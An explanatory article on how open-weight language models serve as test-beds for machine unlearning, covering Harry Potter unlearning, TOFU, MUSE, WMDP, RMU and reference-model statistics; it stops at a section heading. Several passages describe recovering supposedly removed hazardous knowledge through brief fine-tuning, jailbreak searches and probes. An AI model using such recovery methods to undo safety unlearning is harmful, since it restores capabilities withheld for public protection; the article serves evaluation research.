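# Open-weight language models as test-beds for machine unlearning

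## What machine unlearning is and what a test-bed supplies

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained machine-learning model while leaving the rest of its abilities intact. The idea is older than today's language models and grew largely out of data-protection law, which raised the question of what a company should do with a trained model when someone whose records went into it asks for deletion. With language models, researchers also try to remove the text of copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A test-bed is a fixed setup for checking whether an unlearning algorithm has worked and comparing it with others. It consists of one model, a body of knowledge to remove, another to keep, and an agreed set of tests. The test-beds described here use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

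### How a model holds knowledge

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model's knowledge shows up in these probabilities. For example, *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that after the words "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, puts almost all of its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione".

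Nobody can point to where that fact is stored in the weights. Many documents contributed to it, and the weights involved also serve other purposes. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database. One can, however, search the training data and delete entries from it, much as one would with a database.

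A developer can fully remove the influence of unwanted texts by deleting them from the data and training a new model from scratch, since texts absent from training cannot have shaped the weights. But this takes a lot of computation. Llama-2-7B, a small model, took over 184,000 GPU-hours to train (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Retraining discards all of that work, and the next deletion request may require doing it again. Early researchers looked for methods that needed less computation. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe the best known, SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a sub-model on each and later retrains only the sub-models whose shards held the deleted item. SISA keeps the guarantee of full retraining, but the developer has to plan for it before training begins, so it cannot be applied to a model that already exists.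 Most unlearning algorithms for language models therefore start from the finished model and change its weights directly. Eldan and Russinovich report that theirs takes about one GPU-hour.

### The definition

Let *D* be the training data and *A* the training algorithm, so that the original model is *M* = *A*(*D*). The forget set *F* is the part of *D* whose influence should be removed, and the retain set *R* is the rest of *D*. An unlearning algorithm *U* takes the model and the two sets and returns an unlearned model, *U*(*M*, *F*, *R*). This model is judged against the reference model *A*(*R*), which is trained with the same algorithm on the retain set alone.

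Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for one thing), so each procedure yields a spread of possible models rather than a single one. Exact unlearning, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, state it, requires the two spreads to coincide:

*U*(*M*, *F*, *R*) has the same distribution as *A*(*R*).

Giving the same answers to a finite list of prompts does not satisfy this. Approximate unlearning relaxes equality to some defined closeness.

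Unlearning therefore has two aims, to remove the influence of *F* and to keep what the model learned from *R*. The difficulty is in achieving both at once, since scrambling the weights would achieve the first alone and leaving the model unchanged would achieve the second alone.

Language models need a looser definition. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe that full retraining is generally infeasible and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. They therefore adopt a simpler goal, that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should preserve all other content. Often, too, no one knows which documents in *D* taught the model the knowledge to be removed. Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama-2's training data, so they assembled a forget set from the Harry Potter books (2.1 million tokens)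 and synthetic discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them (another million). A forget set built this way is a proxy for the knowledge to be removed, and may represent it poorly. Some traces of Harry Potter survived their procedure, and they guessed that these came from material outside the books, on merchandise or the theme park, that their set did not cover.

### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

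People want unlearning for at least three purposes, and these differ in what would count as success.

A privacy request concerns particular records. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased. Whether that right covers trained models is still disputed, but if it does, the target is a definite set of documents and the definition above fits well. If a person complains that she never consented to the use of her data, retraining without her records may resolve the complaint, even if the new model can still guess things about her from people who resemble her. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call privacy the most viable application of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable data points.

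Copyright complaints also involve identifiable works, but they are often about what the model produces. US law protects expression but not facts or ideas, so a model could keep the plot of a novel without infringing. Removing the works may not stop the infringing output. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a passable Mickey Mouse because those images include people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

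For hazardous knowledge, whether the model can help with, say, a toxic synthesis matters far more than which document it learned from. Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry curriculum is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and deleting all of high-school chemistry would be far too broad. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a capability by combining harmless knowledge that it kept. A reference model trained without the forget set might therefore still have the dangerous capability, in which case an unlearned model could match it exactly, as the formal definition requires, and still be unsafe.

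Which tests make sense also depends on the purpose of unlearning. A membership inference test estimates whether a given text was in the training data, which is what someone demanding deletion wants to know. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this is the wrong measurement for misuse, since the absence of one document does not show the absence of the fact. Good results in erasing documents therefore should not count as evidence about erasing capabilities.

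### Suppression and removal

Suppose a model gives 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, and its developer wants to remove that fact. The developer could train the model to reply that it does not know. The model would stop giving the date, but the date could still be in the weights, which is called suppression, and a rephrased question or a little more training could bring it back.

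For removal, Deeb and Roger propose a counterfactual test. Imagine that the true year had been 1949. Would the weights after unlearning differ in any predictable way? If so, they still carry the date. Write *Y* for the correct answer, *θ* for the weights before unlearning and *I* for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Removal then means

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0.

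The formula only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge, such as whether an event happened in 1948 or 1949, not whether it happened in 1948 or a million years ago. Deeb and Roger estimate the quantity for a real model by trying to recover the fact, rather than computing it. For a test-bed, a workable criterion is that removal has succeeded when the knowledge is no easier to recover from the unlearned model than from one that never had it.

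Sources distinguish suppression from removal in different ways. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a middle level between them, at which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but not gone, and treats true forgetting as an open challenge. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" only for retraining without the data and for methods that reproduce or provably approximate it, so most unlearning methods for generative models count as suppression.

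The difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters more when other people hold the weights. A company that serves a model through its own interface can add filters, monitor use and patch the model later, so suppression plus filters may be enough for some purposes. When a developer releases the weights, its filters are not included in the download, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can keep training it. Even a little training can have a large effect. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning (brief further training) on as few as 10 examples largely undid a model's safety training. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, which restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on other such facts.

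### "Who's Harry Potter?" and the benchmarks that followed

The best-known early attempt on a language model is Eldan and Russinovich's, from October 2023. They wanted to approximate, for every token in the books, what a model that had never read them would have predicted. Simply training against the text works poorly. If the book has a character say "Hello. My name is Harry", a penalty on "Harry" mostly damages the model's grasp of "my name is". They built substitute predictions in two ways and combined them. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and marked down any token whose score went up as a result:

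*v*(generic) = *v*(baseline) − *α* · max(0, *v*(reinforced) − *v*(baseline)),

where each *v* is a list of scores for the possible next tokens, "reinforced" refers to the further-trained copy, and *α* was 5. They also had GPT-4 list names and phrases peculiar to the books along with bland replacements (about 1,500 in all, "Hogwarts" becoming "Mystic Academy"), and took the model's own predictions on the translated text as the baseline scores. Then they fine-tuned the model on the original text with these generic predictions as its targets.

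Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method worked by their own measures. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero. A familiarity score based on the model's completions of 300 prompts fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and none of its scores on seven general benchmarks dropped by more than 0.026. Eldan and Russinovich did not fully trust these results. They compared checking an unlearned model to jailbreaking one, released the weights and invited others to find what knowledge of Harry Potter remained.

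Lynch and colleagues took up the invitation and got mixed results. Familiarity stayed below the original model's under most of their attempts to raise it. But that score is higher for text full of Harry Potter terms, which the model had been trained to avoid. The unlearned model did about as well as the original on trivia questions, and slightly better on short answers. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, roughly a tenth of the books, brought familiarity close to the original level. The unlearned model also did worse than the original on English mythology, which was not a target of the unlearning.

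The evidence on other languages is less clear. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model easily identified Harry Potter and Dumbledore when asked in Russian. Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearning carried over to Russian and Spanish to a fair degree, though Llama-2 was too weak in both languages for a firm conclusion. Both findings can be true, since average performance may fall while the model still answers some questions correctly. Together, the retests suggest that the procedure changed how the model writes about Harry Potter much more than what it has stored, a difference the original tests could not have shown.

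Named benchmarks with targets and tests fixed in advance appeared in 2024. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented authors. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and MUSE evaluates an unlearned model in six ways.

### The parts of a test-bed

The Harry Potter experiment already contained most of what a test-bed needs, and its gaps are instructive.

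| Part | What it fixes | In "Who's Harry Potter?" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The starting weights for every algorithm | Llama-2-7B, chat version |
| Target | The knowledge to remove, and a forget set that stands for it | The books, plus synthetic text about them |
| Material to keep | A retain set, and boundary knowledge (harmless knowledge close in subject to the target) | Seven general benchmarks; no boundary knowledge |
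| Reference | A model with the same training minus the target | None for Llama-2 |
| Tests | Questions, recovery attempts and a scoring rule | 300 prompts for completion and 30 for next-token probabilities; no further training |
| Budget | The computing and data available for unlearning and for recovery | About one GPU-hour to unlearn; nothing set for recovery |

A recovery result is hard to interpret without a reference model and a stated budget, and both are easy to leave out. Suppose the target knowledge returns after 200 steps of further training. Deeb and Roger point out that we cannot tell from that number alone whether the knowledge was still in the weights or the model has just learned it afresh. Training a reference model for the same 200 steps provides a comparison. The budget matters because enough training on the right texts will teach a capable model almost anything, so a report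 that the knowledge did not come back means little unless it states how hard the researchers tried to recover it. Xu and colleagues ask for a sampling budget and an estimate of uncertainty with each score, and for pass marks that researchers set before they judge the outcome.

Almost all of this requires the weights. Unlearning algorithms change them, some tests read the model's internal activations, and relearning tests train the unlearned model further to see how quickly the knowledge returns. Another research group can repeat the comparison only if it starts from the same weights. A researcher with a text-only interface can do little besides ask questions, which are a poor way to tell whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. Downloadable weights alone do not supply the reference, because most developers who publish weights keep the training data private. To get the reference,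 a researcher needs either a fully open model, whose data, code and intermediate checkpoints are also public, or a target that the original training data could not have contained, such as the lives of invented authors.

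## Choosing the trained model and the knowledge to remove

The choice of model and the choice of target, the knowledge to remove, depend on each other. Researchers cannot test whether an algorithm removed the target if the model never knew it, and a reference model is hard to build if the model learned the target from many web pages. Some researchers therefore teach a model new facts and then try to remove them. Others try to remove what the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

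### What a suitable model needs

The model has to know the target well before anyone tries to remove it. On questions with four options, guessing already gives 25%. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*a* − 0.25)/0.75.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that Zephyr-7B, a chat model from 2023, gets 44.0% of their cybersecurity questions right. That makes *k*, the share of answers the model knows, about 0.25, so an unlearning algorithm has only a quarter of the answers to remove. In biology Zephyr-7B scores 63.7%, which makes *k* about a half and biology a much better test. The assumption that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer is crude, since it can often rule out one option, but *k* is still a better estimate than raw accuracy of how much there is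 to remove.

Researchers also need to know what data the model was trained on. The developers of Llama-3 and Qwen3 keep their training data private, so *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026), a test of whether models forget people, takes its facts from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 January 2023, which was probably in both models' training data. This is a sensible way to find facts that a model is likely to have learned, but it doesn't show where else in the training data those facts appeared.

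Size matters because a fair comparison takes many runs, with several algorithms each tested at several settings and recovery attempts made on every result. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are small enough for a university group to do this. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, let a researcher see when the model learned the target. They also make it possible to restart training from a point before the material was used, which takes less compute than training from scratch. The licence has to let people alter the weights and publish the altered version so that others can check whether the knowledge is gone. The model should also resemble the ones people use, or the result will be of little practical interest.

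It is hard to find all of these properties in one model. Larger models know more but take more compute to work with, and the gain in knowledge can be small. Yi-34B, for example, has almost five times as many parameters as Zephyr-7B but gets only 49.7% of the cybersecurity questions right. Requiring public training data rules out most of the widely used open-weight models.

Models that resemble deployed ones can also be harder to experiment on. People mostly use chat models, but when Li and colleagues wanted to train an unlearned model further on plain text, they found Zephyr-7B difficult to fine-tune because of its chat training and went back to its base model, Mistral-7B. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Researchers who work with the Harry Potter books often train the model on them first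 to make sure it knows the content. That paper skips this step because training large mixture-of-experts models can be unstable. As a result, it has less control over what its models know, though their design is more modern.

### Teaching the model something and then removing it

TOFU is the cleanest example of adding knowledge in order to remove it. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, and a model learns about these authors by fine-tuning on the 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10%), and the rest form the retain set. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks for erasure. They also require that the computation used for unlearning should grow in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out retraining on everything else.

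In a trial, GPT-4 invented 50 authors, giving most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often using "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers" in their book titles. A language model might guess such details without having seen the profiles, so a correct answer would be weak evidence that the facts were still in the weights. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

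TOFU also includes questions that are progressively less related to the target, covering the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general. Maini and colleagues tried four baseline algorithms, and none unlearned the forget set effectively.

MUSE uses real text from BBC News and the Harry Potter books. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists Llama-2-7B as the usual model for the news and ICLM-7B, also open-weight, for the books. Three of MUSE's six criteria are whether the model can still reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about its content, and do well on the material to keep. The other three are whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data, how the algorithm copes with larger forget sets, and how it copes with successive removal requests.

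The main advantage of both test-beds is that a researcher can make a reference model by fine-tuning the same starting model on the retain set alone, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. With invented authors, the reference model has never been trained on the target. This is less certain with Harry Potter, because the web is full of discussion of the books and the starting model may have learned the plot before fine-tuning.

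The knowledge is less realistic. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that facts learned in fine-tuning do not reflect the knowledge in a deployed model, where the target is entangled with everything else the model has learned. A model fine-tuned on TOFU learned an invented author's birthplace recently and from one source, and nothing else it learned depends on that fact. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that tests on fine-tuned facts overstate how well unlearning withstands further training. So success on TOFU shows that an algorithm can remove recently learned facts when their exact training text is known, but not that it can remove a subject learned in pretraining. Failure is probably more informative, because these are about the easiest conditions an algorithm will face.

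### Removing what the model learned in pretraining

The alternative is to download a model and remove knowledge it already has. *ICCU* (2026) notes that this works for WMDP because its subject matter overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining data, so researchers don't have to train the model on it first. RWKU takes the same approach, targeting knowledge about 200 famous people. Maini and colleagues are doubtful about such targets because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to forget a former president, and they expect erasure requests to concern people who appear in few documents. RWKU is still useful as a hard case because hazardous knowledge, like knowledge about famous people, is spread over many documents.

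This approach usually lacks a reference model because the training data is private, so researchers aim for chance accuracy instead. Chance accuracy is a poor substitute because a model that had read general biology but no dangerous virology would probably still score above the 25% expected by chance on some questions about dangerous virology, by ruling out implausible options. An unlearned model that scores exactly 25% may therefore have lost too much. Hubble and Deep Ignorance, two projects that trained models both with and without chosen material, provide reference models for a few targets.

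Another difficulty is deciding where the target ends. Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a set of four topics, around this problem. One topic is the Challenger disaster, the 1986 loss of a space shuttle. They list 25 facts about it and ask for each in three ways: directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the event), and indirectly, without naming the event. The questions about knowledge the model should keep begin with other facts about the same shuttle and move outwards in 16 steps to other missions and accidents. Others cover things that only share a word with the target, such as the depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep.

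Peleg and colleagues then unlearned the disaster from Llama-3.2-3B twice with each of several algorithms, first using a forget set of only direct questions and then using the full SUITE training set, which adds reverse questions and a wider range of knowledge to keep. With NPO, an algorithm that lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, the model still produced 96% of the facts in response to at least one kind of question after the narrow training, and 12% after the full training. Part of this improvement is unsurprising because the full training set includes one of the kinds of question used in the test. With RMU, the algorithm that Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, the model still produced every fact after both kinds of training. These figures cover one topic and one small model, but they suggest that a poor forget set can make a decent algorithm look useless.

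### How experts wrote WMDP

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the main public test-bed for hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI organised the work, which cost over $200,000.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. For each subject, they first laid out the stages an attacker would have to go through, called a threat model, and then asked what someone would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The questions cover the stages unevenly. In cybersecurity, 1,242 questions concern finding vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks, which Li and colleagues say is usually the hardest stage, and only 20 concern gathering information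 about the victim.

Publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers, so the questions test closely related knowledge. Some cover precursors, which an attacker would have to learn first. Others cover less sensitive topics in the same area, or one component of a weapon. Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because removing it would make a model less useful to people who protect others.

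Li and colleagues then filtered the questions, dropping every one that experts judged sensitive. Biology and chemistry raised the most concern, so two further experts reviewed every question in those subjects. Lawyers checked the set against US export controls. The filtering removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept these as a private test.

Comparing WMDP scores requires checking which version of the benchmark each paper used. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's summary of the first release, reports 4,157 questions. According to the project's notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms (a catalogue of open-source software), the team revised the benchmark in April 2024. They removed cybersecurity questions that were too long to run conveniently and biology questions that people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had found not dangerous enough to include.

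Papers also differ in what they use as the forget set. Li and colleagues want to remove a whole area of knowledge from a sample of it, so they use biology research papers and cybersecurity passages from GitHub rather than the WMDP questions. The biology papers include those from which the experts drew their questions, so the forget set and the test are not fully separate. *EvoMU* (2026) uses the biology questions themselves. A model may then do badly on WMDP because it has learned to avoid those particular answers, so its score is not directly comparable with one from Li and colleagues' set-up.

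### Scores before and after unlearning

Li and colleagues used RMU to make three open-weight chat models unlearn biology and cybersecurity. RMU fine-tunes a few layers so that the model's activations on forget-set text move towards a large random vector, which later layers cannot use, while its activations on ordinary text change little. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. The last three columns come from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge whose 57 subjects include virology and computer security.

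| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU, all | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

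The biology and cybersecurity scores fall most of the way to chance, while the MMLU average drops by at most two points. Three older algorithms did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB lowered the biology score the most of the three, but only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted that the benefit would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities. The scores in the chemistry column are therefore a useful control. They barely change, so RMU did not simply make the models worse at hard technical questions.

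However, the MMLU average hides a serious loss. Virology scores are close to chance in Zephyr-7B and below it in Yi-34B, and computer security scores fall by 20 to 38 points. These are introductory questions that a student might ask. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to their retain set, general Wikipedia text from which RMU could not learn to separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology. They had also collected retain sets in biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them, perhaps because training on them restored some of the knowledge it was removing. A test-bed without questions this close to the target knowledge would not have detected the damage.

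### From the proxy to the hazard

Concluding that a model is safer because it has a low WMDP score requires three assumptions, each of which has problems: that the model has lost the knowledge behind the questions, that it has also lost more dangerous knowledge, and that an attacker would have needed the model to get that knowledge.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the knowledge is gone. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaking prompts also failed on the unlearned Yi-34B after 2,500 steps, though it succeeded on the original model in under 50. That comparison used one question from each subject. For an open-weight model, the argument is weakest on fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues unlearned Mistral-7B and then trained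 it further on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance recovered. Without a reference model, they could not tell how much of this was fresh learning. They also say they designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can unlearn just before serving the model.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That is reasonable for a model nobody has tampered with, because nothing else would explain the low score. But an unlearned model has been trained to lower this score, so it may score low even if it still has the knowledge.

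The 122 withheld biology questions test whether more dangerous knowledge disappears too. Zephyr-7B had about the same accuracy on them as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is good evidence because accuracy on the public questions might well have stopped tracking the more dangerous knowledge after unlearning. But it covers one model, one algorithm and one subject, and there is no such check for cybersecurity. The private questions also have the same writers and multiple-choice format as the public ones, so agreement between the two sets doesn't show what would happen if someone asked the model for extended help.

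A common objection to removing hazardous knowledge is that the real obstacles to building a biological weapon are materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. They are probably right that knowledge still matters. They also concede that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. Multiple-choice questions on isolated facts are also a poor test of Barez and colleagues' worry that a model could rebuild a lost capability from the knowledge it kept.

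WMDP is therefore good for finding algorithms that fail. If the biology score stays at 60%, the knowledge is still there. A score near 25% makes an algorithm worth testing further.

### Newer, larger and reasoning models

Most of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. *Distinguishable Deletion*, published in May 2026, still uses Zephyr-7B for WMDP. Keeping an old model is useful because new results stay comparable with earlier ones. But many open-weight models of 2026 are far larger, and many have a different internal design or write out their reasoning before they answer.

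The WMDP results give some evidence that RMU also works on larger models. Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B started about 11 points above Zephyr-7B in biology, and RMU brought all three down to between 30% and 34%. But Li and colleagues ran the rival algorithms only on Zephyr-7B, where they did badly, and the fine-tuning test only on Mistral-7B. Their results therefore don't show how the algorithms compare on larger models, or whether knowledge is easier or harder to recover from them.

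Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router that sends each token to a few of them. Unlearning could fail here in a way that it cannot in an ordinary model. The algorithm might train the router to send forget-set text to experts that don't contain the relevant knowledge, and leave the experts that do contain it unchanged. The model's score would then fall even though the knowledge was still there. *GRIP* (2026) proposes constraints on the router during unlearning, and *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* runs WMDP on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two small models from 2024.

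ShadowBench has the most direct evidence for reasoning models. Maharjan and Liu describe a person without naming them and ask the model to pick another fact about that person from a list. Their main target was Elon Musk, and their models were Qwen3-8B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and Llama-3-8B, which does not by default. They kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly by working out who was meant, so both models started at 100%. They then used three algorithms to unlearn Musk, with 300 questions and answers about him, and counted how often the model still chose the right fact and how often his name appeared in its written reasoning.

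NPO gave the clearest result on Qwen3-8B. The overlap in wording between the model's answers to direct questions and the correct answers fell from 0.311 to 0.112, so by that measure it had forgotten a good deal. Yet it still correctly answered 64.9% of the questions without a name and wrote Musk's name in 92.2% of its reasoning, which a test with only direct questions would have missed. The other two algorithms give weaker evidence, because the model still answered direct questions almost as before and could therefore be expected to answer indirect ones. They sharply lowered the probability of the correct wording, but the overlap only fell to 0.272 and 0.282.

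Llama-3-8B seemed to forget Musk. It got 35% to 40% of the questions right, and his name appeared in no more than 36% of its reasoning. But its accuracy on questions about people close to Musk also fell, from 100% to between 36.5% and 52%, so much of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

Maharjan and Liu then tested whether Qwen3 relies on the name. They took 50 questions that it had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name while reasoning, and accuracy fell to 63%. The awkward instruction may explain some of that fall, but probably not all of it. They also used NPO to make the model unlearn other people. The name came up in more than 74% of the reasoning for well-known people and never for obscure people, but the model still chose the right fact about obscure people 60% to 90% of the time. Searching the reasoning for the name would therefore miss knowledge the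 model retains about obscure people, who are the most likely to ask for erasure.

Reasoning may not have caused the difference between the two models, because Qwen3-8B is also newer than Llama-3-8B and was trained on different data. Running the same unlearned model with reasoning switched on and off would be a better test. ShadowBench's results for models that had not undergone unlearning give a hint about scale. Removing the name lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on lesser-known actors by 20.63 percentage points, so even very large models depend on names to retrieve facts. An algorithm that breaks the link between a name and the facts could probably make a large model appear to have forgotten them too.

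On this evidence, failures found in small models are more likely than successes to carry over to more capable ones. A more capable model usually knows more about the target to begin with and has more ways of working it out from other knowledge. This argument is plausible, but the experiments leave it largely untested. The largest models that these researchers unlearned, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, both came out before WMDP, and the one newer reasoning model has 8 billion parameters. None of them unlearned a large reasoning model. Until someone does, a new test-bed would do well to include an old model for comparison and a recent one, and preferably a third that is several times larger.

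| Test-bed | Model | Origin of the knowledge | Reference model | Fit for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | An open-weight model after fine-tuning on the invented authors | Fine-tuning | Yes, the same model fine-tuned without the forget set | Comparing algorithms on the erasure of a few people's records |
| MUSE | Llama-2-7B (news), ICLM-7B (books) | Fine-tuning, and for Harry Potter perhaps pretraining too | Yes, though less clean for Harry Potter | Removal of published text, including repeated requests |
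| RWKU | Open-weight models as downloaded | Pretraining | No | A hard case: people who appear in very many documents |
| WMDP | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, Mixtral-8x7B | Pretraining | No | Ruling out algorithms that leave hazardous knowledge in plain view |
| SUITE | Llama-3.2-3B and two others | Pretraining | No | Checking where forgetting stops |
| ShadowBench | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B | Pretraining | No | Checking whether a model can still work out whom it was meant to forget |
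| Hubble, Deep Ignorance | Models trained for the purpose | Pretraining, with chosen material put in or left out | Yes | Judging removal against a model that never learned the target |

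## Building a reference model that never learned the material

A low score on the forget set is weak evidence of removal when there is no reference model to show how low it should be. Chance accuracy, the usual substitute, can be too low a target. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model could learn that trick from ordinary exam papers without reading about dangerous viruses. Zephyr-7B scored 31% after RMU, so it may have scored below a model that never learned the subject. That could happen if the algorithm trained the model to avoid correct answers, which would require the model to retain some information about which answers are correct.

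*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) states that accuracy on the forget set should match the reference model's. Higher accuracy means the algorithm removed too little, and lower accuracy means it removed too much, which is also a detectable difference from the reference.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, give an example from models that answer questions about images. They reordered the answer options and tested the models again on questions from the forget set. The unlearned models answered 25% of them, which looks low on its own but is about four times the reference model's 6%. A reference model also makes it possible to interpret measurements with no obvious target value, such as the probability of a sentence.

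### TOFU's forget-quality statistic

TOFU reduces the comparison to a single number. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for the unlearned model and for a reference model fine-tuned only on the retain set. The ratio compares the probability a model assigns to wrong answers with the probability it assigns to the right one.

One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. GPT-4 paraphrased the correct answer to a question about her genre and also wrote wrong answers in the same form, such as one giving her genre as romance. There are five wrong answers to each question. Write *q* for the question, *c* for the paraphrased correct answer, *w* for a wrong answer and |·| for length in tokens. The truth ratio is

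*R* = (average over the wrong answers of *P*(*w* | *q*)^(1/|*w*|)) / *P*(*c* | *q*)^(1/|*c*|).

The exponents stop a long answer from counting as unlikely just because of its length. If a model gives the correct answer 0.6 on this scale and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, *R* is 0.5, which means the model favours the correct answer. A model never trained on text about Montenegro should give romance and historical fiction about the same probability, which puts *R* near 1. It won't be exactly 1, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a reference model rather than a fixed value. They use a paraphrase of the correct answer because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

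They then compare the two models' collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*₁(*x*) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most *x*, and *F*₂(*x*) the same share for the reference model. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|.

The test converts *D* into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this forget quality. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 means that they probably differ. Comparing Llama-2-7B before any unlearning with the reference on the forget set of 20 authors gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Researchers still use forget quality, for example in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), and some papers report its logarithm.

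A high p-value only shows that the test found no difference, and its power to find one depends on the size of the forget set. The smallest set has two authors and 40 questions, so the gap *D* has to reach roughly 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With the 400 questions of the largest set, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The same gap could therefore pass on the smallest set and fail on the largest. The test also ignores which question each ratio belongs to, so an unlearned model could match the reference overall and still retain particular facts that the reference was never trained on.

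*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares unlearned and reference models on the original answers and on paraphrases of them, and finds that forget quality depends heavily on which wording is used.

Forget quality can also be high in a model that no longer works. When Maini and colleagues tried to make models forget ten authors, several reached high p-values but lost much of their ability on everything else. One unlearned Llama-2-7B answered a question about an author's plans with text that trailed off into "running running running". A model in that state probably doesn't prefer the correct answer, so it can resemble a model that never learned it. Maini and colleagues therefore plot forget quality against a separate measure of usefulness. With only two authors to forget, Llama-2-7B stayed more useful, but none of the four algorithms brought its forget quality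 above 0.01. Those failures are convincing because the test is least sensitive on the smallest set.

### Hubble: the same text with and without insertions

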